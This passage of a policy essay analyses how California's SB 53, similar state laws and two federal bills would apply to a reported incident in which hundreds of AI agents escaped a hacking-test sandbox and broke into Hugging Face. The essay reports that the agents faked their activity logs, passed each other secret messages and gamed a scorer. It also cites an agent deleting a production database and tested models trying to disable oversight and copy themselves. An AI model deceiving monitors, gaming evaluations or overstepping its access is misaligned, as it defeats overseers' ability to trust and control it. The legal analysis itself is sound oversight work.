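The loss-of-control branch comes closest to describing the event. SB 53 does not define loss of control, but about 700 agents attacking another company without instructions would surely count. The branch excludes the event only because it requires loss of control "causing death or bodily injury."

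The deception branch is the only one that does not require actual harm, and it is the hardest to apply. In late July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at the think tank Institute for Law and AI, went through its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought each condition might hold but doubted that all of them did.

They were unsure whether the agents had been deceptive, because the agents might simply have used every means available, and public reports had not yet shown whether the agents tried to hide what they did. The evidence of deception has since grown stronger. According to a summary by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR's August report found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are hard to see as anything but an attempt to mislead whoever was monitoring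 the agents.

KQED wrote that the law's condition about evaluations expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the condition more narrowly, and the text supports them. The condition excludes only a test designed to elicit "this behavior," which is deceiving the developer to get around its controls, but OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure hacking ability. The act also requires courts to interpret it liberally in favor of its purposes, which is another reason to read the exclusion narrowly. The exclusion would not apply to the agents that reached the internet in May, since they were in training.

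The remaining condition is "materially increased catastrophic risk," which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to meet. They wrote that autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in what models can do, and this break-in fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. One could reasonably argue that it did meet the condition. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control, and both happened outside a laboratory in this break-in. The break-in also showed that hundreds of agents could organize themselves, which OpenAI had not planned for. But the law does not specify a baseline for the increase, so a company that wants to avoid reporting can argue that its models were already this dangerous.

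The state accepted that the hack did not have to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold." A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report of "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company. Snow spoke sixteen days before OpenAI and METR published their full accounts, so the office reached its view without the evidence about faked logs. That evidence strengthens the case for requiring a report, though the break-in probably still doesn't meet the law's catastrophic-risk requirement.

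The developer is the first to apply this test, using facts that only it has. Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that this gets the order wrong, because officials often need more information to tell whether an agent was deceptive or an incident showed increased risk, and incident reports are supposed to supply it. Eight months before the break-in, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a more general complaint about enforcement in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), pointing out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

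A clear duty to report would probably not have protected Hugging Face either. If OpenAI's 15 days had started with the first alert on June 27, the report would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the attack. The act also gives the emergency office no power to stop a test. The office can pass a report to the attorney general, the governor or federal agencies, but they would have had to act under some other law. The main benefit would have come afterwards, because the state could have had an official account in July instead of waiting for the one OpenAI chose to publish in August.

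Other provisions of SB 53 fit the break-in better than the reporting rule does. A large developer's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms." Every three months, the developer must also send the emergency office a summary of any assessment it has made of those risks. The attorney general can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, even if no one has been harmed. These provisions satisfy the first four questions but are weak on remedy, because the company writes the framework and can promise as little as it likes.

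### How the definition narrowed

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. His first, SB 1047, passed the Legislature in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to keep the ability to shut them down, take reasonable measures against critical harms and hire outside auditors. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical." Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" and that any rules should rest on evidence.

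Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts to study the question. In June 2025 they recommended that developers report incidents to the government, and cited other industries in which governments collect reports of equipment failures and "near misses." SB 53 was Wiener's attempt to put their advice into law, and the July version followed it fairly closely. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described that version, along with amendments Wiener had agreed to, in its July 16 analysis. The table compares the July version with the law Newsom signed.

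| Reportable event | July 2025 bill | Law as signed | Would the July bill have covered the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model's weights | Any unauthorized access, change or copying | Only if it causes death or injury | Unclear |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Same | No |
| Loss of control | Death, injury or damage to property | Death or injury | Yes |
| Deceiving the developer | Any, outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably |
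| Reaching a danger threshold set by the developer | First time a model does so | Dropped | Possibly |

The loss-of-control row matters most. In the July bill, a year before the break-in, the committee planned to define property as "tangible or intangible." Hugging Face lost control of credentials and private code and had to rebuild servers, and OpenAI could hardly have argued that this damaged no property, so the July definition would have covered the break-in.

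By September the definition had changed to limit some kinds of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of September 11, listed this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns." The bill's author had also dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Assessments of risks from internal use would now go to the state confidentially instead of to the public.

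In July the committee broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, and the final act kept the lower number. The July property clause was open to some fair criticism. An agent that deletes a customer's files against instructions has arguably caused property damage through loss of control, and reports like that could overwhelm a state office. The Legislature could have set a minimum amount of damage or counted only damage to outsiders, but it removed property from the loss-of-control branch altogether. A similar property clause remains in the act's separate whistleblower chapter, where theft of model weights counts as an incident if it damages property.

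It is harder to say which opponent wanted which change. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless it was amended. In a letter dated August 11, 2025, between the two analyses, OpenAI (2025) urged California to let companies follow federal and global safety regimes, and compared state regulation to burdening the state's aerospace industry during the space race. OpenAI's rival Anthropic supported the bill. Newsom's veto also gave him unusual leverage. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with the governor to write a bill that was meaningful "and that he would sign."

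Haste after an incident cannot explain this miss, because the law predates the break-in by more than nine months. Its supporters had also debated SB 1047 for most of 2024, waited for an expert report, and taken SB 53 through several committees. California legislated in the calm conditions that Bainbridge wanted for Congress, and the law still missed the break-in, probably because the calm helped the opponents. They could point to specific costs, while supporters had no accident to point to and faced the charge that the danger was science fiction. In its letter of support, Anthropic had urged California to govern AI "thoughtfully today" and not "reactively tomorrow." The July draft was the thoughtful version, but the state did not enact it.

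Wiener has since said that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, which is plausible. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours when an incident demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Its list of incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of controls, which fit the break-in much better than SB 53's descriptions do. But a developer could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, much as it can under SB 53. SB 1047's other duties might have mattered more, since outside auditors could have asked why OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7.

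### New York and Illinois

Arnold and Llerena found that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have since adopted SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so a company in OpenAI's position would have the same argument in all three states for not reporting.

New York's legislature began with a different definition of an incident. The bill it passed in June 2025 covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft of model weights, and critical failures of controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. As in California, negotiations with the governor narrowed the definition.

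The main remaining difference between the two laws is the reporting deadline. The California committee noted in 2025 that New York's bill gave developers 72 hours to report, against California's 15 days, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) shows that the shorter deadline survived. Under that deadline, a developer would have had to report an event like the one on June 27 by June 30, almost two weeks before the attack. But a shorter deadline doesn't help if the definition leaves out the event. Neither law applied in July 2026 anyway, because both take effect at the start of 2027.

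From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits may partly make up for the definition, because an auditor could find a loss of control that the company had no duty to report, although up to a year late.

States have good reason to use the same definition, since a developer can then file one report for the same event everywhere. But any mistake in California's text now applies in three states. Arnold and Llerena would make theft of weights and loss of control reportable even when they cause no harm. They would also cover unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or that show a failure of security. They argue that a wide definition is manageable as long as the report stays short, and that states should keep narrow definitions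 for more burdensome duties. A wide definition seems right for loss of control. "Unexpected" events are harder, because developers run thousands of tests and something unexpected happens in many of them.

### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On August 22, 2026, Chen (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had previously fought the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That article also reported that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes by their models within days of OpenAI's, and that California's law had not applied to any of them.

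Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, connected the request to the break-in. The common suspicion that a large company wants rules its smaller competitors cannot afford is weak here, because SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue and a wider law would therefore fall mostly on OpenAI and its largest rivals. OpenAI had also already published more about the break-in than SB 53 would have required, and a wider rule would make those rivals do the same. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI asked only after the event had become public and the state had said the law did not cover it.

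The request came nine days before the Legislature's session ended on August 31, which left almost no time to write and pass an amendment. In September, Mission Local still described the reporting rules as covering a limited set of incidents. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still had work to do, including getting enough information on serious incidents. The next session opens on December 7, 2026.

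A spokesperson for Newsom defended the law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." The act requires the state's Department of Technology to review only three of its definitions each year from 2027: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The review need not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the part of the law that missed the break-in.

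### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took another route. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, his office opened an investigation in September and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October. He sued the company on November 16. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported his claim that the company's lack of safeguards led to the break-in, and Holtzclaw's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reported the broader charge that its products lack adequate safeguards.

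The unfair competition law behind the suit prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and courts have applied it to almost every kind of business. Public nuisance, the suit's other basis, covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, such as those to health or safety. Neither requires a death. SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, so both claims remain available. OpenAI therefore cannot defend itself simply by showing that it had nothing to report under SB 53.

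However, a company cannot easily tell in advance what a broad law requires, and a judge without technical training will have to decide what counted as adequate containment in July 2026. OpenAI can argue that the standard did not exist when its engineers made their decisions, and the state can respond with the company's own timeline, which shows two warnings from the same test before the attack.

The allegation that OpenAI officials admitted to more than 80 losses of control matters most for reporting. No court has tested it, and "losing control" could mean anything from a break-in to an agent that opened the wrong file. Most of these incidents presumably harmed nobody outside OpenAI, so even the July 2025 wording would not have covered them. Only a definition that counts loss of control without harm, as Arnold and Llerena propose, would have led to reports on most of them. If the number is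 anywhere near right, the state could have seen a pattern in those reports well before July.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot," the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The company concedes that it could have responded sooner but maintains that it thought the hole was closed when it resumed testing. According to The Next Web, it is rewriting its safety rules because of the incident. If it has already made the changes that the state wants a court to order, the case may mainly concern penalties and what OpenAI knew in June.

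The state may learn more about OpenAI's safeguards and response from the lawsuit than it could have from an incident report. METR's investigators had agreed not to assess either, and SB 53 would have required a report of only a few sentences. In a lawsuit, the attorney general can demand internal messages and question staff under oath.

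## The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is a bill in the US House of Representatives that would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

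No accident prompted SB 53, but the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited two incidents. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they wrote that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the break-in and a June episode in which the government forced two Anthropic models offline. On the more likely reading of its text, the bill would have covered neither incident.

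### Companies and models

The posted draft of the U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would act through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The bill applies to "covered technology," meaning an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at prevailing US cloud prices. A company is a covered entity if it meets three conditions:

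1. It operates a covered technology, or a system that contains one.
2. It makes that technology available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year.

OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered entity, although the third condition is badly worded. If "such technology" means a single model, no model could bring a company under the bill in its first calendar year on sale, because it would have earned nothing the year before. GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model in the break-in, became widely available only in July 2026. The more natural reading adds up the revenue from all of a company's models above the cost threshold, and OpenAI earned billions of dollars from its models in 2025. On either reading, a start-up that had trained a very expensive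 model but not yet sold it would have no duties under the bill.

The bill also exempts a company that operates a covered technology "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only." Read literally, this would exempt any company that runs even one such system purely for research, as every large developer probably does. A court would presumably reject that reading.

Sol very probably cost more than $100 million in computing power, though OpenAI has not published the figure. The research prototype, which OpenAI describes as similar in scale, probably did too. The Act's shutdown duty probably covers the prototype. A company qualifies through the models it offers to third parties, and the duty then extends to any "covered technology of such covered entity," whether or not the company offers that technology to others. Broadband Breakfast instead wrote that covered systems are those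 that companies offer to third parties, which would leave out the prototype.

Changes in computing prices can affect whether a model meets the bill's cost threshold. Suppose a model's computing power would cost $150 million at today's prices. If cloud prices fell by 40%, the same computing power would cost $90 million, and the bill might no longer cover the model even though the model hadn't changed. The bill does not specify whether to use prices at the time of training or at the time of an incident.

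### What counts as an incident

A covered incident is one that a company must report and that allows DHS to issue an emergency order. The bill lists four kinds, and each counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." (Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.) If we ignore that exemption, the break-in fits two of the four kinds.

| Event in the bill | Did it happen in the break-in? |
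|---|---|
| The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | No published account describes this |
| Unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | No |
| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Probably, since agents faked parts of their activity logs |
| A "loss-of-control scenario" | Probably |

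The Kill Switch Act defines loss of control, which SB 53 leaves undefined, as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI could argue that its agents pursued the intended goal of doing well on the test and that only their methods were unintended. Lieu came close to making this argument himself in an August op-ed, *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), where he wrote that the model "was just trying to finish its homework."

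The argument would probably fail because the bill's examples of loss of control include altering safety restrictions and subverting a monitoring mechanism, which are methods. METR also found that the agents' main goal was to learn how to trick the scorer, which OpenAI did not intend.

Neither of the two branches that fit the break-in requires anyone to die or lose money. The bill therefore handles harm much better than SB 53, which did not cover the break-in because nobody was hurt.

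These branches, however, are very broad for models already in use. Lieu's op-ed describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's production database in April and then admitted it should have asked first. If the model behind it was expensive enough, that was arguably a covered incident. An agent changing a settings file without permission is arguably one too, because the bill counts altering "operational rules." Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* described the power as applying when a system pursues an unauthorized goal in a high-stakes setting, but in the bill's text a high-stakes setting is only one example. A company whose agents do millions of tasks a day could have to send the government a great many reports. The bill forgives trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days, which would excuse a late report but not reduce the number due.

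### Was the break-in a test?

Most commentators who looked at the exemption thought it would exclude the break-in. Fox News wrote that the incident would probably not trigger the kill switch "under the bill's current language." TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) concluded that the event "may not itself qualify."

The case for this reading is that the agents were working on ExploitGym tasks throughout and attacked Hugging Face because of the test. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI that the incident occurred "during an internal evaluation." The bill doesn't define "structured testing," but a set of 898 scored tasks clearly fits the ordinary meaning of the term. The exemption appears in the definitions of both a covered incident and loss of control, so a court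 would be unlikely to treat it as a drafting error.

The opposite reading starts from the bill's definition of red-teaming, which must take place "in a controlled environment" and simulate real-world conditions. OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's production servers, and they were not a simulation. On this view, the test legally ended when the agents escaped the sandbox. Lieu has compared the bill to crash-testing cars. If a car leaves the test track and hits a neighbor's house, few people would call the damage part of the test. Under the first reading, an agent could also escape during a test and spread across the internet for months, still trying to raise its score, without ever causing a covered incident, which would be absurd.

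But the definition that supports this second reading also weakens it. The bill defines red-teaming as "structured testing" that meets three requirements, one of which is a controlled environment. "Other structured testing" must then be testing that fails at least one of the three, which could be the controlled environment. Once the agents left the sandbox, the test would no longer count as red-teaming, but the wider exemption would still cover it.

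The break-in probably falls outside the Act's scope, because the plain words favor applying the exclusion. A lawyer could reasonably reply that "other structured testing" must also be controlled, since courts often limit a general phrase to things of the same kind as the specific term before it.

Much depends on who interprets the words first. A company decides whether it has had a covered incident to report, and OpenAI would have had strong reason to decide that it had not. The secretary of homeland security decides whether to issue an emergency order, which takes effect at once, so the secretary's reading would hold unless a court overturned it. The same phrase could therefore excuse a company from reporting and still allow the government to shut its model down, though in July a report would have been more useful than a shutdown.

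The exemption does the most harm before the break-in. An outside agency could have used the warnings of June 27 and July 5, but they came from OpenAI's own network during the test, so even the second interpretation might not cover them.

The bill might apply to the agents in the May events but not to those that attacked another company, because the May agents were in ordinary training runs and not in a test. Even the May agents might fall outside the bill, since a model partway through training may not yet have used $100 million of computing power.

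On August 6, Lieu cited similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta, which also happened during cybersecurity tests, as a reason to pass the bill before the end of the year, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a repost of a CNBC story. The exemption would probably exclude those incidents too. These escapes happened during tests because a test of hacking ability gives a model targets, encourages it to attack them and often removes the filters that would normally stop it.

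### Why drafters exempt testing

There are good reasons to treat tests differently. Testers deliberately try to provoke the behavior on the bill's list. In the sponsors' announcement, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cited controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Without an exemption, each such result would be a covered incident. The developers that tested hardest would file the most reports and run the greatest risk of an emergency order, which would discourage testing. Shutting down a model that is safely inside a laboratory would also protect nobody.

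Lieu came closest to giving his own reason in the CNBC interview, when answering the charge that the bill would stifle innovation. "We don't slow down how they build their models," he said, and he said the duties apply "after you complete your model." Supporters describe the bill the same way. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch."

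Lieu's op-ed compares the emergency power to the government's powers over contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. Regulators mostly use those powers on products that have reached the public. The comparison works for a chatbot on sale, but not for OpenAI's agents, which left the sandbox by themselves.

These reasons all concern what happens inside a test, so they don't justify exempting what a model does to outsiders after it escapes. SB 53's exclusion is narrower and covers only evaluations designed to elicit the behavior in question. The Kill Switch Act could better serve its purpose by applying its "controlled environment" requirement to all exempt testing, not only red-teaming.

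The drafters can hardly have overlooked the break-in, because the draft predates its disclosure. The sponsors did have two days after OpenAI's disclosure in which to change the text, and apparently they changed nothing of substance:

- U.S. Congress recorded the introduced bill under the same long title as the draft.
- PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a summary of the introduced bill, lists the draft's cost and revenue lines, deadlines and penalties.
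- Broadband Breakfast linked to the introduced version in November and quoted the testing exemption in the draft's words.

The sponsors included the break-in in their announcement, though two days gave them little time to redraft the definition and a hasty change would have carried risks. Lieu's August 14 op-ed also opens with the break-in but does not mention the exemption, though TechRepublic had pointed out the problem 18 days earlier.

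### An order that comes after the incident

DHS could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred." Several supporters described a broader power. Carson said in the sponsors' announcement that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm," and Lieu's op-ed refers to a model "that poses a catastrophic risk." The bill mentions credible risk only as something for DHS to consider when writing rules about the companies' own controls. *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* (MacKenzie), from Carson's organization, more accurately describes a shutdown "after a serious incident."

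Two of the four kinds of incident require no harm, so an order issued "after" an incident could still come before a catastrophe. If a model were caught hiding its actions in June, an order could follow before the model did any damage in July. This is the best defense of the wording, but it depends on somebody outside the company knowing about the June event.

The reporting rule makes that unlikely. A company would have 15 days after becoming aware of a covered incident to report it. OpenAI identified its agents on July 20, so a report on the break-in would have been due by August 4, ten days after the company stopped all use of the main model. DHS could investigate and issue subpoenas without a report, but only once it knew which company to investigate.

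The duty to keep a kill switch would have changed little either. The bill requires a company to be able to stop a model's inference (running it to produce output), cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI tried to stop its agents and couldn't. OpenAI did not know what they were doing, and when it found trouble, it let the test continue or restarted the test. Even without the exemption, the bill's main duty would be a cause miss.

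A switch also has physical limits. Stopping inference at OpenAI would have halted the agents, because their models ran on the company's computers, but any code they had left on Hugging Face's servers would have stayed there. A switch also would not stop a copy that a model had made of itself on another machine, although the bill lists unauthorized access to a model's weights as an example of loss of control. Lieu told CNBC that the bill does not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He called them "a difficult problem," because people can change a downloaded model however they like.

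DHS would have to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. This would let it correct some of the bill's mistakes, for example by lowering the revenue threshold or accounting for how companies release weights. But the bill doesn't instruct DHS to update the definition of a covered incident or to define structured testing. SB 53's annual review has the same gap.

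The other deadlines are in an odd order. The rules requiring a shutdown capability would be due 90 days after enactment, but the government's voluntary standards on how to shut a model down would be due at 180 days, so companies might have to build the capability three months before getting that guidance.

### Who could pull the switch

Before issuing an emergency order, the secretary of homeland security would consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto it. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could be as mild as suspending some accounts. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then check.

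A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If DHS didn't decide within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no end date for the order. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

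These safeguards are weaker than those in Dodd-Frank, under which several agencies must approve a liquidation and a judge can block it, whereas a single cabinet member could shut down an AI model. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* reported critics' worry that the power could be used as a political weapon. It noted that the Trump administration had already barred Anthropic from federal use after the company refused to let its models power autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The broad definition of an incident makes this worry more serious, because a hostile secretary could probably find a qualifying event at any large developer.

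Lieu responds that the government already shuts models down, and does it badly. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30. Lieu said the government had improvised with "a blunt trade instrument" that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, and that procedure should not be invented during an emergency.

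This is the strongest part of the sponsors' case, but the June episode fits their bill poorly. According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The model did not resist a shutdown or hide anything from a monitor, and nobody reported deaths or $100 million in losses. One could argue that it was pursuing a goal Anthropic had not intended, but the researchers' work also looks a lot like red-teaming. The sponsors said the bill would deal with models that have "insufficient guardrails," yet weak guardrails are not on its list of incidents. Even under the bill, the government would probably have had to use export controls in June, and it would remain free to use them again.

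Other critics object to any compulsory switch. An op-ed in CyberScoop urged Congress to reject the bill, arguing that mandatory kill switches would threaten critical infrastructure and weaken American leadership in AI. The danger is real if hospitals or power companies come to depend on a model the government can turn off. The bill tells DHS to consider this danger when writing the general rules, and suggests moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, but it requires only that an emergency order be proportionate. Foreign customers may worry too. Politico's report on the bill, reposted as *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just asked diplomats to rebut talk of an American kill switch over technology other countries use.

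*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, objects that the bill takes its ideas from science fiction. This objection was stronger before July, when hundreds of agents escaped their controls and some faked their logs. An October article excerpted on Lieu's own *Artificial Intelligence* page reported the more practical complaint that kill-switch proposals are closer to political theater than to workable policy. That complaint is partly fair in the case of the break-in, since OpenAI had the means to stop its models all along.

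Supporters can reply that no law currently guarantees that a company can shut its AI down. In the sponsors' announcement, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that a company could build a product so deeply into its customers' systems that shutting it down became impractical, and that it would be better to forbid this in advance. The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters, with majorities in both parties, supported requiring companies to have a shutdown capability. The poll figure does not show whether voters want the secretary of homeland security to control it.

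### The bill in December 2026

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, with no recorded votes. By October 19 it had 12 cosponsors, ten Democrats and two Republicans. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on November 18, and he told Bloomberg Government that month that Congress could pass the bill in the session between the election and the new year. If it doesn't, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. By then Lieu will be in the leadership of a Democratic House, which should improve the bill's chances and make it easy for him to rewrite the exemption.

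He may intend to deal with testing elsewhere. In July he promised a stricter bill on what companies must do before they release a model, and in late November he was still drafting one on testing, audits and disclosure. Moran had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in June. Separate bills are reasonable if they all pass. If only the Kill Switch Act does, federal law will contain an emergency power that its sponsors say was inspired by an accident in a test, but a company that has the same accident again will be able to argue that the law does not apply.

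## The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, the same day Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act is much longer but is aimed at the same companies. It would make AI developers report accidents to the Department of Commerce, require outside checks on the largest developers' safety work, and let the secretary of commerce suspend a model. It would also override state laws such as SB 53.

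Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, called the break-in at Hugging Face "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in the bill's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under the bill, but the government might not have been able to suspend the models involved. The bill sets a low bar for reporting and a much higher one for suspension, whereas the Kill Switch Act uses one definition for both.

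### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations. It sorts developers into tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
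| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with Commerce |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent, over 36 months | Hire a licensed organization to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The lowest tier has no revenue test, so a start-up that trains a frontier model and sells nothing must still report accidents. The upper tiers require a developer to meet both a revenue test and a spending test, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion without making a sale would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a safety framework.

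OpenAI would be in the top tier. The research prototype would probably count as a frontier model, though OpenAI's lawyers might argue otherwise because the company never released it. The definition covers only models "made available or used" in interstate commerce, but OpenAI did use the prototype, and courts read "commerce" broadly. Developers must also state whether an incident involved internal use, which would make little sense if unreleased models did not count.

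### Reporting the break-in

The bill defines a critical safety incident much as California's SB 53 does, but omits two of the conditions that kept SB 53 from covering the break-in. Unauthorized access to a model's weights counts even if nobody is injured, and so does loss of control. The other two categories, harm from a catastrophe and deception of the developer, are almost the same as in SB 53.

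The loss-of-control branch consists of the words "Loss of control of such model," which the bill, like SB 53, does not define. The break-in fits the ordinary meaning of those words.

OpenAI could propose two narrower meanings of "control," but the bill's wording weighs against both. The first is that "control" might mean possession of the weights, which no published account reports leaving the company's computers. But the bill covers theft of weights separately, so this reading would leave the loss-of-control branch covering almost nothing. A better argument is that a developer has lost control only when it can no longer stop the model, which OpenAI could have done throughout. Writers on AI risk often use "loss of control" this way. However, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading control," and an agent can evade its developer's controls while the developer can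 still shut it down.

The bill exempts tests only in the deception branch, and only if they were designed to elicit deception. The attack on OpenAI's own network would therefore probably count, as would the escapes at Anthropic and Meta. So would the May incidents during training, if the models had passed the computing threshold by then. The bill is thus much less likely than SB 53 or the Kill Switch Act to miss a later incident.

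Because of this breadth, OpenAI might have owed more than 80 reports if it lost control of agents more than 80 times, as California alleges. The fine is up to $1 million for each day a report is late. It is also unclear whether a model that escapes one sandbox into a second, sealed one has left its developer's control. Companies would report nearly everything or very little, depending on how cautious they are. The bill lets the Commerce Department add to what a report must contain, but doesn't tell the department to define loss of control.

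Developers would have 72 hours to report after learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. This is better than starting the clock when a company decides it has had an incident, because the company cannot gain time by avoiding that conclusion. If the clock had started with OpenAI's discovery on July 5, the deadline would have been July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. The June 27 alert might have started it earlier.

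The new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have to review every report from a developer. State attorneys general could also ask to receive the reports. After an incident, the under secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer, but could not halt a test.

The outside assessors might have helped more. Very large developers would have to give their verification organization access to staff and records on request, so the organization could have asked OpenAI why the tests resumed on July 7. If new information showed that the company's safeguards were no longer adequate, the organization would have seven days to report this to Commerce. An organization that reached that conclusion on July 5 could have reported it as late as July 12, after the attack on Hugging Face had begun.

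The developer would choose and pay its assessor, as Enron chose and paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, writing about an earlier draft of the bill in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), argued that auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees will compete to cause them the least trouble unless a capable regulator sets standards. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department license assessors, set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke licenses. But the bill would also protect assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, because a victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. That would remove much of an assessor's financial reason to be careful.

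### Suspending a model

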